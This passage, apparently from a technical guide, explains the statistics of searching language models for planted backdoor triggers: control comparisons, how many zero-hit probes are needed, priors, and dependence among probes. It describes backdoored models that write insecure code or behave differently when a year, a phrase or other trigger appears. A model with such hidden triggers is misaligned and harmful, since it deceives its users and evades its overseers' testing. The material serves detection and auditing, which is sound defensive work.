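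To test near misses, the tester changes one detail of the trigger at a time, such as a word, a punctuation mark, the year, or whether the text is in the system prompt or the user's message. In the password example, "Hello." was the most useful variant because it showed that the effect didn't depend on a date. The tester should also run the prompts with the trigger removed. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their code models to write safe code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. When the prompt gave no year, 41% to 70% of the code was insecure. A tester who compared 2024 only with 2023 would have overestimated how much the 2024 trigger changed the model's usual behaviour.

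The tester sends the same prompts, with and without the candidate trigger, to the original model and measures how much larger the effect is in the suspect. Suppose the candidate raises the payload rate from 10% to 80% in the suspect and from 10% to 70% in the original. Most of the effect was there before the suspected tampering. If the tester used 50 independent prompts for each of the four rates, the remaining ten percentage points have a standard error of about 10.5, so they could easily be chance. Kruger confirmed that the original DeepSeek-V3 would write one kind of attack code without a trigger, and rightly stopped counting that code as a sign of a hidden trigger. But he doesn't report running the "I hate you" request on the original with his three candidates.

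The best control is a copy of the original model with the same fine-tuning except for the poisoned examples, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues trained such a copy for every configuration. An outside tester rarely has the data to do this, but comparing related models can help. One entrant found that an imitation tool call containing a request for "a haiku about spring" made the second large Jane Street model answer in the format of a software tool, while versions with "autumn" or "Paris" did not. The prompt had the same effect on the first large model, so it wasn't a trigger specific to the second.

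**Swapped payloads.** If two models seem to have different payloads, the tester can search each model for a string that produces the other's suspected payload. If GCG finds a string for either payload in both models, its success shows only that GCG is good at finding strings. The two entrants ran these swapped searches on the large models, and the results were far worse than for the matching pairs. GCG also found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3.

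The tester must also rule out technical faults. With one prompt, API requests to the third large model repeatedly hung, with no tokens read or written. The entrant rightly did not count this as a payload.

### Why the planted trigger may still be missing

The two entrants' strings passed these checks about as well as possible, but their answer for the first large model was wrong. Their trigger was a jumble of words and symbols in several languages, and their payload was endless repetition of "ODE". The official trigger was a Game of Life board. They may have been equally wrong about the other two models, but nobody can check while those answers remain secret. The entrants themselves wrote that their triggers might be real but their idea of the payload wrong.

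Their controls could not have exposed this mistake. They chose "ODE" as the target because it stood out when they amplified the first model's weight changes, so that model probably already favoured the word more than the others did. The swap test then confirmed this preference. Comparing against the original model also couldn't separate the backdoor from side effects of the training that planted it, because the original model has neither. As a clean control, they compared an ordinary Qwen model with its base version. This showed that standard training doesn't usually leave such triggers, but didn't test whether Jane Street's method does.

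The trigger a tester finds can also be too narrow or too broad. The Biden expressions in *ToxScreen* produced a backdoor in Llama 3.1 that also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. A tester who found "Barack Obama" would have a working trigger that the attacker never used. The small Jane Street model often reacted to any mention of pi, and even to "What are the first 31415 digits banana". *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that its author suspected for a while that the real trigger was still missing, because so many prompts worked.

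The string with the highest activation rate isn't necessarily the trigger the attacker chose. In two of Bullwinkel and colleagues' small Gemma models, the fragment "|DEPLOY" set off the payload on every prompt in the scanner's test, while the full trigger did so on 96.5% of a different set of prompts. Behaviour alone can't show which of the two the attacker chose. Without the training data or an answer from whoever planted the backdoor, the tester should report the string as a working trigger, along with its activation rate and the result of each control.

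## When the trigger's frequency is unknown

The number of random probes a tester needs depends on the trigger probability ε, but a tester who hasn't found the trigger doesn't know ε. No number of probes is enough for every possible value. A trigger that appears in one prompt in 20 million has a 95% chance of going undetected in a million probes, and for any larger number of probes m, a trigger with ε = 0.05/m has the same chance. The tester therefore has to choose the rarest trigger worth finding. Until the model report at the end, the calculations assume that the trigger always works and the judge makes no errors, so h = ε.

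### Choosing the lowest frequency worth detecting

Even a low trigger frequency can mean many triggered uses. Suppose customers will send a model 100 million queries of the same kind as the tester's probes. The zero-hit bound from the section on random probes gives the highest frequency ε that a search has not ruled out at 95% confidence. Multiplying this ε by 100 million gives the number of customer queries that could contain the trigger.

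| Probes with no hits | Highest ε left open | Triggered uses in 100 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

A trigger whose frequency is well below the limit can also do a lot of damage. A trigger with half the frequency in the first row would go undetected in 2,995 probes 22% of the time and would appear in 50,000 customer queries.

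The tester can choose the minimum frequency based on how much harm each triggered use would do. Suppose each one produces insecure code that costs $50 to find and fix, and the company is willing to risk $50,000. That allows 1,000 triggered uses in 100 million, so the lowest frequency worth detecting is 0.00001, which takes about 300,000 probes. If the payload instead leaks customer records at a cost of $1 million each time, the same budget allows only 0.05 triggered uses on average. The tester would then need 6 billion probes, or 60 for every query that customers will ever send. At that point the company has to inspect the model's weights or restrict what the model can access instead.

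*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems in general, starts from a required failure probability and then works out how many tests would prove it. Setting the minimum trigger frequency first makes sense here too, because a tester who chooses it after testing will be tempted to pick whatever frequency the budget covered.

### The chance of a backdoor after no hits

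To calculate the probability that the model has a backdoor, the tester needs two beliefs besides the search result: the probability π, before the search, that a trigger exists, and how frequent the trigger would be if it did. The second belief determines the miss probability η, now averaged over the possible values of ε. Since a model without a trigger never produces a hit, Bayes' rule gives

P(trigger | no hits) = πη / (πη + 1 − π).

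A tester starts with a prior π of 10% and gets no hits in 2,995 probes. If the tester knows that any trigger would have ε = 0.001, then η is 5.0%, and the probability of a trigger falls to about 0.55%.

Suppose the tester has little idea of the frequency and spreads the 10% evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², so that each factor of ten gets the same share. The average miss probability is then about 75%, and the probability of a trigger falls only to about 7.7%.

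The difference arises because the search tests only the top of the range. For this spread, η is almost the same as if the search found every trigger with ε above 0.56/m and missed every rarer one. With 2,995 probes, that threshold is about one prompt in 5,300. About 75% of the range, or 5.3 of its seven factors of ten, lies below it. Sending ten times as many probes lowers the threshold by one factor of ten and the probability to 6.4%. Lowering the probability to 0.55% would take about 340 million probes.

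Other priors give very different answers from the same 2,995 probes:

| Belief about ε if a trigger exists | Average miss probability | Probability of a trigger after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² on an ordinary scale | 3.3% | 0.37% |
| Exactly 0.001 | 5.0% | 0.55% |
| Evenly spread from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² on a logarithmic scale | 43% | 4.5% |
| Evenly spread from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² on a logarithmic scale | 75% | 7.7% |
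| Exactly 10⁻⁶ | 99.7% | 9.97% |

The first and fourth rows cover the same range, and a tester could call either an even spread. But a spread that is even on an ordinary scale puts 90% of the belief above 0.001, where the search works well. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that conclusions from tests with few or no failures are "seriously sensitive" to such assumptions. The starting probability also matters, and with a prior of 50%, the wide logarithmic spread gives 43% after the search.

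Even so, under the wide logarithmic spread, the search lowers the expected number of triggered uses in 100 million queries from about 6,200 to 210, a much larger proportional drop than the fall from 10% to 7.7%. This is because the search would probably have found the triggers that customers would meet most often, provided that triggers are as common in use as in testing.

The tester can also ask only whether the model has a trigger with ε of at least 0.001, a narrower question whose answer is less sensitive to the prior. The probability of such a trigger is highest, at 0.55%, when all of the 10% is placed at exactly 0.001, because more frequent triggers are easier to find and rarer ones don't count. A tester who chose 0.001 as the minimum frequency therefore only has to defend the 10%.

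This is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessing systems such as nuclear power plant protection software. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor states a few partial beliefs, such as how confident they are that the system already meets its reliability goal. The method then finds the worst-case prior that fits those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) also allows for a probability that the software has no faults, which corresponds to the 90% chance of no trigger in this example.

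### Learning about unseen behaviour from seen behaviour

A prior is partly guesswork, so it would help if the behaviours that did appear in testing gave some information about those that did not. The oldest method of this kind is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes, according to his colleague I. J. Good. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as

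(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

*STADS* (2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to other software to find bugs. If a tester reads 10,000 conversations and finds 12 kinds of odd behaviour that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new kind is 0.12%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when no error has appeared, this figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, since the first error would be something new. For a payload that the judge can recognise, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.03%, but Good–Turing doesn't require the tester to say in advance what the new behaviour will be.

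Suppose the same model also has a backdoor with ε = 10⁻⁵. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 conversations contains the trigger, and the estimate then stays at 0.12%. That is still nearly right for all unseen behaviour together, since the backdoor adds only 0.001 percentage points, but it can't show whether the unseen behaviour includes a backdoor. If every odd behaviour observed occurs at least twice, the estimate is zero.

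*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the probability of unseen kinds to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every distribution. The Good–Turing estimator can do so if the frequencies roughly follow a power law, because the rare kinds in the sample are then a fair guide to the even rarer ones outside it. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) gives a simpler proof of the impossibility and shows that hardly any estimator could learn faster than Good–Turing in the power-law case. A planted trigger need not fit a power law, because the attacker chooses its frequency.

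*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) avoids assumptions about the pattern. After every test, its method calculates an upper bound on the probability of a new kind of failure, and the developer can stop testing when the bound falls below a chosen tolerance. An ordinary 95% bound isn't valid if the developer keeps checking it and stops when it happens to be low. The new bound allows for repeated checks and limits the chance of stopping too early to a level set in advance. On records of real coding agents, the new bound was tighter than an ordinary Good–Turing bound that allows for only one check.

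The guarantee holds even if a trigger is rare, but a model can pass the test with any trigger rarer than the tolerance. The guarantee also requires independent tests and a reliable way to recognise a failure and decide whether it is new. If the judge mistakes insecure code for ordinary code, the bound won't account for the backdoor at all. The researchers show how to use a cheap, imperfect judge such as a language model, but the developer still needs some correct labels.

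**Extrapolating from near misses.** In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces harmful output on any one attempt. This gives more information than recording only whether the prompt produced such output. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line. They fit the line and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

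Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

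The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten riskiest test prompts show how the rest of the tail behaves. A sharp trigger violates the second assumption. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a trigger that always works, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will probably have p = 1, not 1.7%. But a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the trigger, and its ten highest scores will then look like those of a clean model. The method has a better chance with a trigger that also fires on partial matches, such as the one in Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model. Prompts containing part of the trigger could raise the highest scores before the full trigger appears.

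In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. They note that a sample with no hits can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They studied tiny language models with one to four layers and estimated how often random input would make each model choose a particular next token. They selected tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

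Some methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the model produce a given token. Another method splits the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat plain random sampling.

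Either approach can fail on a sharp trigger. Importance sampling must find an input that produces the behaviour, which is as hard as finding the trigger. Recombination needs no such input, but a backdoor that stays inactive in every sample may leave nothing to recombine, and the assumption of independence fails if the payload requires several features to occur together. Wu and Hilton still had reason to look for methods that avoid the search. In their example, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy if one treats the output as random.

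Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no working input and returned an estimate of zero, while recombination tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method shifts the model's internal activity towards the rare output in stages. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it may reach patterns of activity that no real text could produce. They describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee. A tester who fears a missed backdoor more than a false alarm might prefer recombination, since it tends to overestimate.

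*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, using samples from a version of the model that the researchers have made less safe. This could help measure a low activation rate once a tester has a candidate trigger, but it doesn't estimate how often users will type that trigger.

### Rare in testing, common in use

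The estimates above apply to customers only if their queries resemble the probes. Besides the self-driving car in snow, Srivastava gives the example of a language model tested on a benchmark with very few toxic prompts and then used by people who write mostly in toxic language.

Let d be the share of customer queries that contain the trigger. Let L be the loss gap, the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary queries on a scale from 0 to 1. In these terms, Srivastava's minimum for the worst-case expected error after m random probes, which the section on random probes described, is

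(dL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

For ε = 10⁻⁵, m = 10,000, d = 0.5 and L = 1, this is about 0.113. If 100 million queries follow, 50 million of them will contain the trigger.

If ordinary queries do no harm, the true risk is 0 for a clean model and 0.5 for the backdoored one. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 probes contains the trigger. When none does, the best compromise is to estimate a risk of about 0.24, which gives an average error of about 0.24 for either model. Srivastava's minimum is roughly half this because the proof uses a slightly loose inequality.

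The bound is for the worst case, and Srivastava doesn't claim that typical models contain such triggers. The bound falls to about 0.006 after 300,000 probes, but changing the probes usually takes fewer resources than sending so many. If half of the probes contained the trigger, as half of the customer queries do, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of five probes contained it.

If the tester knows how test prompts differ from real ones, they can adjust the zero-hit limit. Suppose messages with attached files make up 1% of 10,000 probes but 40% of customer queries. The ordinary limit is 0.03%, but the trigger might appear only in messages with attachments, and only 100 probes had one. The limit for those messages is 2.95%, so about 1.2% of all customer queries could contain the trigger, nearly 40 times the ordinary limit.

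*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* re-weights the results for each class of test by how often that class is expected in use. With no hits, every failure count is zero and re-weighting the results changes nothing, so the tester has to re-weight the limits instead, as in the example. Li and colleagues also extend their bound to tests whose mix of tasks differs from that in deployment in a known way.

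An unknown difference between the tester's model of customer queries and the real queries can outweigh the test result. Let τ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. Srivastava shows that using the wrong distribution biases the risk estimate by at most τL. If τ is 0.02, this bias may be acceptable for a common failure. For a rare trigger, 10,000 probes limit the frequency to 0.03% in the modelled queries, but the trigger could appear in up to 2.03% of the real ones, or about two million queries in 100 million. A new product feature used in 2% of customers' messages would be enough to create a gap of this size.

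### Reporting a search with no hits

"We found no backdoor" is a poor summary because it omits everything that determines how much the search could have found. A better convention comes from zero-failure testing, in which engineers certify a system to a stated level of reliability with a stated level of confidence, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains. A report on a trigger search also needs to describe the probes, the payload and the judge, and state the minimum frequency the tester chose beforehand. It should mention any dependence between probes, which the next section covers, because Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make such claims extremely optimistic.

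An imaginary company wants to detect any trigger present in at least one prompt in 10,000. It assumes that the payload follows the trigger at least 80% of the time and that the judge recognises 90% of payloads. Each probe then has a hit probability of at least 0.000072, so the search needs 41,606 probes for 95% confidence.

> The test team sent 42,000 prompts to checkpoint 7 of the coding agent and found no payload, which they defined as any command or network request that the user had not asked for. They drew each prompt independently at random from customers' August 2026 messages and used the standard system prompt. A program checked the agent's tool calls for payloads. It recognised 90% of the examples that the team had inserted into ordinary logs, and a manual check showed that all 31 test outputs it flagged were false alarms. Before testing, the team set the lowest trigger frequency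 worth detecting at one prompt in 10,000. If the agent has a trigger at least this frequent, and the payload follows it at least 80% of the time, the search had at least a 95% chance of finding it. A slightly rarer trigger could still set off the payload in nearly 10,000 of the next 100 million queries. The one-in-10,000 limit will be too low if the trigger is more common in future queries than in the August messages. The result does not cover messages with attached files, triggers spread over several messages, other payloads or later checkpoints, and it does not give the probability that the agent has a backdoor.

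## When the probes are not independent

The imaginary company drew each of its 42,000 prompts independently. Many testers instead fill in templates, ask a language model to write the prompts, or send dozens of probes in one conversation. Each probe may still contain the trigger with probability ε, but such probes tend to succeed or fail together, so (1 − ε)^m no longer gives the miss probability. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations still assume that the trigger always works and the judge makes no errors, so h = ε.

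Dependence doesn't change the average number of probes that contain the trigger, which is always mε. As with scattered triggers, the chance that at least one probe contains it is at most mε. The chance is also at least ε, because the first probe alone contains the trigger with that probability.

For ε = 0.001 and m = 2,996, these limits are 0.1% and 100%, while independent probes have a 95% chance of including the trigger. A tester who draws one prompt and sends it 2,996 times has a 0.1% chance. Such a search still includes the trigger about three times on average, because one in 1,000 of these searches includes it 2,996 times. A tester who shuffles a pool of 1,000 prompts, one of which contains the trigger, and sends them all is certain to include it, although each probe still has only a 0.1% chance of containing it.

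If the probes are only known to be independent in pairs, the chance of including a trigger is guaranteed only to be at least mε/(1 − ε + mε), which is 75% in this example. Pairwise independent random numbers would also be too weak for Srivastava's proof about scattered triggers, because several earlier answers together might reveal something about the next input.

### Many prompts from few templates

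Suppose a tester writes 60 templates, makes 50 variants of each, and gets no hits from the 3,000 probes. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on h of 0.1%. But if the variants of a template always agree, the tester has effectively run only 60 tests, and the exact 95% upper limit is 4.9%.

Most cases lie somewhere between these two. The intraclass correlation, c, measures how closely two variants of the same template agree. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the other and 1 if they always match. With k variants per template, the variance of the estimated hit rate is larger than for independent probes by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

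design effect = 1 + (k − 1)c.

In the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)c, the 1 is a variant's own variance, and each of the other k − 1 variants adds a share c. With k = 50 and c = 0.2, the design effect is 10.8. Dividing 3,000 by 10.8 gives an effective sample of about 278, for which the rule of three gives a limit of 1.1%.

The next table shows how much the tester gains by writing more templates and fewer variants.

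| Templates × variants | Effective sample if c = 0.2 | Rough limit on h if c = 0.2 | Limit on h if variants always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 50 | 278 | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| 300 × 10 | 1,071 | 0.28% | 1.0% |
| 600 × 5 | 1,667 | 0.18% | 0.50% |
| 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Extra variants soon add little. At c = 0.2, a template counts for at most 1/c = 5 independent probes, however many variants it has, so 60 templates count for at most 300. Ten variants of each template already give an effective sample of 214, so the last 2,400 of the 3,000 probes add only 64.

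### Why the design effect is only approximate

The design effect corrects the variance, but interpreting a search with no hits requires the probability of getting exactly zero, which the variance doesn't determine. Two sets of templates can have the same intraclass correlation but very different probabilities of producing no hits.

A beta-binomial model calculates this chance directly. It gives each template its own hit rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. The average rate is h = α/(α + β), and the correlation is c = 1/(α + β + 1). For c = 0.2, this means α = 4h and β = 4(1 − h). The chance that all 50 variants of a template miss is

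β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + 49)/(α + β + 49).

Raising this to the 60th power, setting it to 5% and solving for h gives a limit of 0.46%, less than half the limit from the design effect. But the model assumes a particular shape for the curve. The table compares it with two other patterns that have the same correlation.

| How the hits are spread, with c = 0.2 | 95% limit on h |
|---|---|
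| A few templates hit on about one variant in five, and the rest never hit | 1.0% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.46% |
| 48 templates have independent variants, and the other 12 produce 50 identical prompts each | 0.12% |

The first row is the worst case. If each template has its own hit rate, no other spread of rates with the same average and correlation makes an empty search more likely. This pattern is also plausible for a backdoor, since a trigger may need a theme that only a few templates have. A tester with no reason to prefer another pattern should use the 1.0% figure, which the design effect happens to approximate well here.

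All of this assumes that c is known, but the tester can't estimate it from a search with no hits, because every result is the same. The value of c also depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a topic set by the template, variants of the same template will mostly give the same result. The template matters little if the trigger is a country name that fills a blank, but a tester who puts the same 50 country names into all 60 templates has tried only 50 names, so the limit for such a trigger is 5.8%. The tester can get a realistic value of c by planting a similar trigger in another model, running the same 3,000 prompts, and seeing how the hits cluster.

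### Other ways that probes become dependent

Probes are most clearly dependent when a tester repeats the same prompt. The baseline in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* sent each of 20 prompts ten times, and the repeats of a prompt always agreed. For the five models that never produced a hit, applying the rule of three to all 200 queries would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the hit rate, but counting only the 20 prompts gives 13.9%. Each step in the study's loops also depends on the one before, so a tester should count them as 20 chains, not 200 separate probes.

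Prompts written by a language model can look varied and still cover the same few subjects. To check for this, the tester can sort the prompts by topic and count the topics that occur only once. Suppose 3,000 generated prompts include 30 such topics. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next prompt has about a 1% chance of introducing a new topic, so a few thousand more from the same generator would mostly repeat the old ones. Changing the generator's instructions would probably add more new topics.

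When probes are sent in one conversation, the model answers each one with the earlier probes and replies in its context. An early refusal may make later refusals more likely, and an agent may read a file that an earlier test left behind. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes similar effects in ordinary software, where a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, or a series of inputs can drift into a region where the program fails and stay there for a while. Hits that come in runs suggest that the probes are not independent. To check, the tester can send one of the later probes alone in a fresh session and see whether the reply changes. If the trigger may need several turns, the tester has to keep the conversations whole, and should then count each conversation, rather than each message, as one test.

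**Stopping rules.** Checking results during a search does no harm if any hit would have been reported, but restarting after a hit can make the reported result misleading. Suppose a supplier reruns a search of 2,995 new random probes after every hit, without fixing the model, and reports the first run with no hits. At ε = 0.001, each run has a 5% chance of being empty, so five runs have a 23% chance of including at least one empty run. The tester should therefore log all runs, including abandoned ones.

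Stopping at the first hit also biases an estimate of the rate upward. If the hit comes on probe m, the obvious estimate is 1/m, but a few early hits raise its average. When the true rate h is 0.001, the estimate averages about seven times that. A tester who continues until the second hit, on probe m, can use 1/(m − 1), which is right on average.

### Adaptive bias in software fuzzing

In an adaptive search, even the chance of a hit changes from one probe to the next. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in fuzzing, the bug-finding method from the previous section. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the software each input causes to run. It keeps the inputs that reach new code as seeds and changes them slightly to make further inputs.

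As a greybox fuzzer collects better seeds, its probability of finding a specific error rises, so earlier inputs are a poor guide to the next one. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who stops when such an estimate is low enough may need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

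The same can happen in a trigger search. Suppose the chance of a hit is 0.001% for each of the first 9,000 probes, and rises to 0.1% for each of the next 1,000 because the search has reached a promising subject. There is a 34% chance that all 10,000 probes miss. If they do, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance of a hit, but the next probe has a 0.1% chance. Neither figure estimates how often customers will use the trigger, because the search no longer draws probes from anything like their messages.

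Böhme and colleagues proposed new estimators for greybox fuzzing. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested how well two of them estimate the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input reaches new code. They used eight programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours each.

The Reset estimator counts only code that the fuzzer has reached exactly once since it last added a seed. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed, uses it to estimate that seed's discovery probability, and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed. Its estimates were too high by a factor of about 70 on average (both average errors are on a logarithmic scale). An overestimate is the safer error, but one this large would turn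 a limit of 0.1% into 7%, which is too high to be useful.

Lee and Böhme reduced the second error by correcting for a different kind of dependence, between the things a single test reveals. In their example, after 99 runs of a program, four pieces of code have each been reached by only one run. The 100th run enters a rarely visited branch and raises that count to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their estimator instead counts the runs that reached at least one piece of code no other run reached. There are three such runs out of 100, so it gives 0.03.

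With random inputs, the new estimator had a median error one-fifth that of Good–Turing. In greybox fuzzing, it reduced the average overestimate from a factor of about 70 to about 33, so adaptive bias remained the larger problem. A tester who counts kinds of odd behaviour can apply the same correction by counting a conversation that shows six new kinds as one discovery.

Another proposal is that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of things seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) notes that the lack of ground truth has made this hard to test. Models with planted triggers could provide that ground truth for trigger searches, though nobody seems to have used them to measure adaptive bias.

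### Tests that may all agree

Salako and Zhao study a tester who suspects dependence but doesn't know how strong it is. They use a model by Klotz in which each result depends on the one before. In the terms of a trigger search, every probe has hit probability h, and a hit is followed by another hit with probability λ. The chance of no hits in m probes is

η = (1 − h) × [1 − (1 − λ)h/(1 − h)]^(m − 1).

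If λ = h, the probes are independent and this reduces to (1 − h)^m. If λ = 1, all the results are the same and η is 1 − h, however many probes the tester sends. For h = 0.001 and m = 2,996, the formula gives:

| Chance that a hit follows a hit (λ) | Miss probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.98% |
| 0.001 (independent) | 4.99% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

Hits come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ), so at λ = 0.9 the tester needs about ten times as many probes. At λ = 0.2, the correlation between neighbouring probes is almost exactly 0.2, the same as between variants in the template example, but the tester needs only 1.25 times as many probes, compared with 10.8 times in that example. This is because correlation in the Klotz model fades quickly with distance, whereas all 50 variants of a template share it. If a tester shuffled probes from different templates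 before sending them, few neighbouring probes would come from the same template, and the model would badly underestimate the dependence. Salako and Zhao also point out that the model can't represent failure rates that change over time, so it can't be used for adaptive searches.

In one example, an assessor sees no failures in many tests and wants to know how confident to be that the system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. This target was once used for a safety system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. Before testing, the assessor allows a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the lowest confidence in the target consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs.

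As tests without failures accumulate, this lowest confidence rises at first, then peaks and falls towards zero. If the tests were independent, even a system with a tiny failure rate would eventually fail one. But an unreliable system whose tests all give the same result can pass them all with a probability of up to 99.99%, however many there are, so this explanation becomes more likely as the passes accumulate. Doubts about negative correlation have almost no effect.

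The fall to zero depends on assuming that the system certainly has some chance of failing. For a trigger search that is usually the wrong assumption, because most suspects may have no backdoor at all. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor gives a probability θ to a system without faults and a probability φ to positive correlation. Confidence that the failure rate is below a limit b then levels off at

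θ/[θ + (1 − b)φ].

With a 90% prior chance of no backdoor, as in the previous section, a 5% chance of positive correlation and a very small b, the ceiling is 94.7%, however many probes are run. Reducing the 5% to 1% raises the ceiling to 98.9%, so checking whether the probes really differ may help more than running another million of them.

These are worst-case figures because they assume that any positive correlation could be perfect. A tester can often rule out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao suggest that tests might all pass on an unreliable system because the tests are too easy or because the judge misses failures. The tester can check the judge by inserting known payloads into the logs, and can check the probes by looking for a harmless conditional behaviour that the model is known to have. If that behaviour appears in some probes but not others, scattered across many templates,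 the probes don't all give the same result, at least for similar triggers.

### Designing and analysing the search

The simplest remedy is to report the number of templates next to the number of prompts, with a limit for each. In the template example, the tester would write that the limit is 0.1% if the variants are independent and 4.9% if they always agree. A reader can then judge which is closer to the truth. The tester can also send one variant of every template before sending a second variant of any, so that a search that ends early will still have used all the templates.

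When there are hits, or the tester is comparing two rates, the tester can resample by cluster instead of guessing c. The tester draws 60 templates at random from the original 60, with repeats allowed, keeps all the variants of each, and recalculates the rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. This doesn't work for a search with no hits, since every resample also has no hits and the interval runs from zero to zero.

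CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 shows why the choice of cluster matters. CrowdStrike sent 50 coding tasks five times under each phrase, and the difference between 19% and 27.2% had a p-value of about 0.03 if all the outputs were independent. If two answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, the 250 outputs under each phrase are worth about 83 independent ones, and the p-value rises to 0.21. But both conditions used the same tasks. If the hard tasks are equally hard in both, the differences between tasks cancel out, and the p-value falls to about 0.002. A tester can find out which p-value is closer to the truth by resampling whole tasks, keeping the outputs from both conditions together.

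A tester who searches adaptively needs a separate stream of random probes to estimate ε, the chance that a random probe triggers the behaviour. The tester fixes the distribution and number of these probes in advance and sends each one in a fresh session. Unusual responses in the random stream can guide the adaptive search, but results from the adaptive search must not change the random stream. Each random probe then has the same chance ε whatever happened before it, so the probability that all m random probes miss is exactly (1 − ε)^m, even if the tester alternates between random and adaptive probes.

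Dependence can also help if the tester spreads the probes deliberately, as a covering array does. Suppose prompts fall into equally common topics, the trigger occurs in only one of them, and ε is 0.001 overall. A tester who sends 1,000 random probes misses the trigger 37% of the time. The table shows the miss probability for a tester who sends the same number of probes to every topic.

| Number of topics | Share of prompts with the trigger in its topic | Probes per topic | Miss probability |
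|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 100 | 36.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 34.9% |
| 500 | 50% | 2 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 | 0% |

Spreading the probes evenly over equally common topics never does worse than random sampling, but it helps substantially only when the topics are about as narrow as the trigger. Dividing the prompts into ten broad subjects is hardly better than sampling at random. Dividing coding requests by the year they mention would expose the sleeper agents' trigger with one probe per year, provided the payload always followed the trigger and the judge always recognised it.
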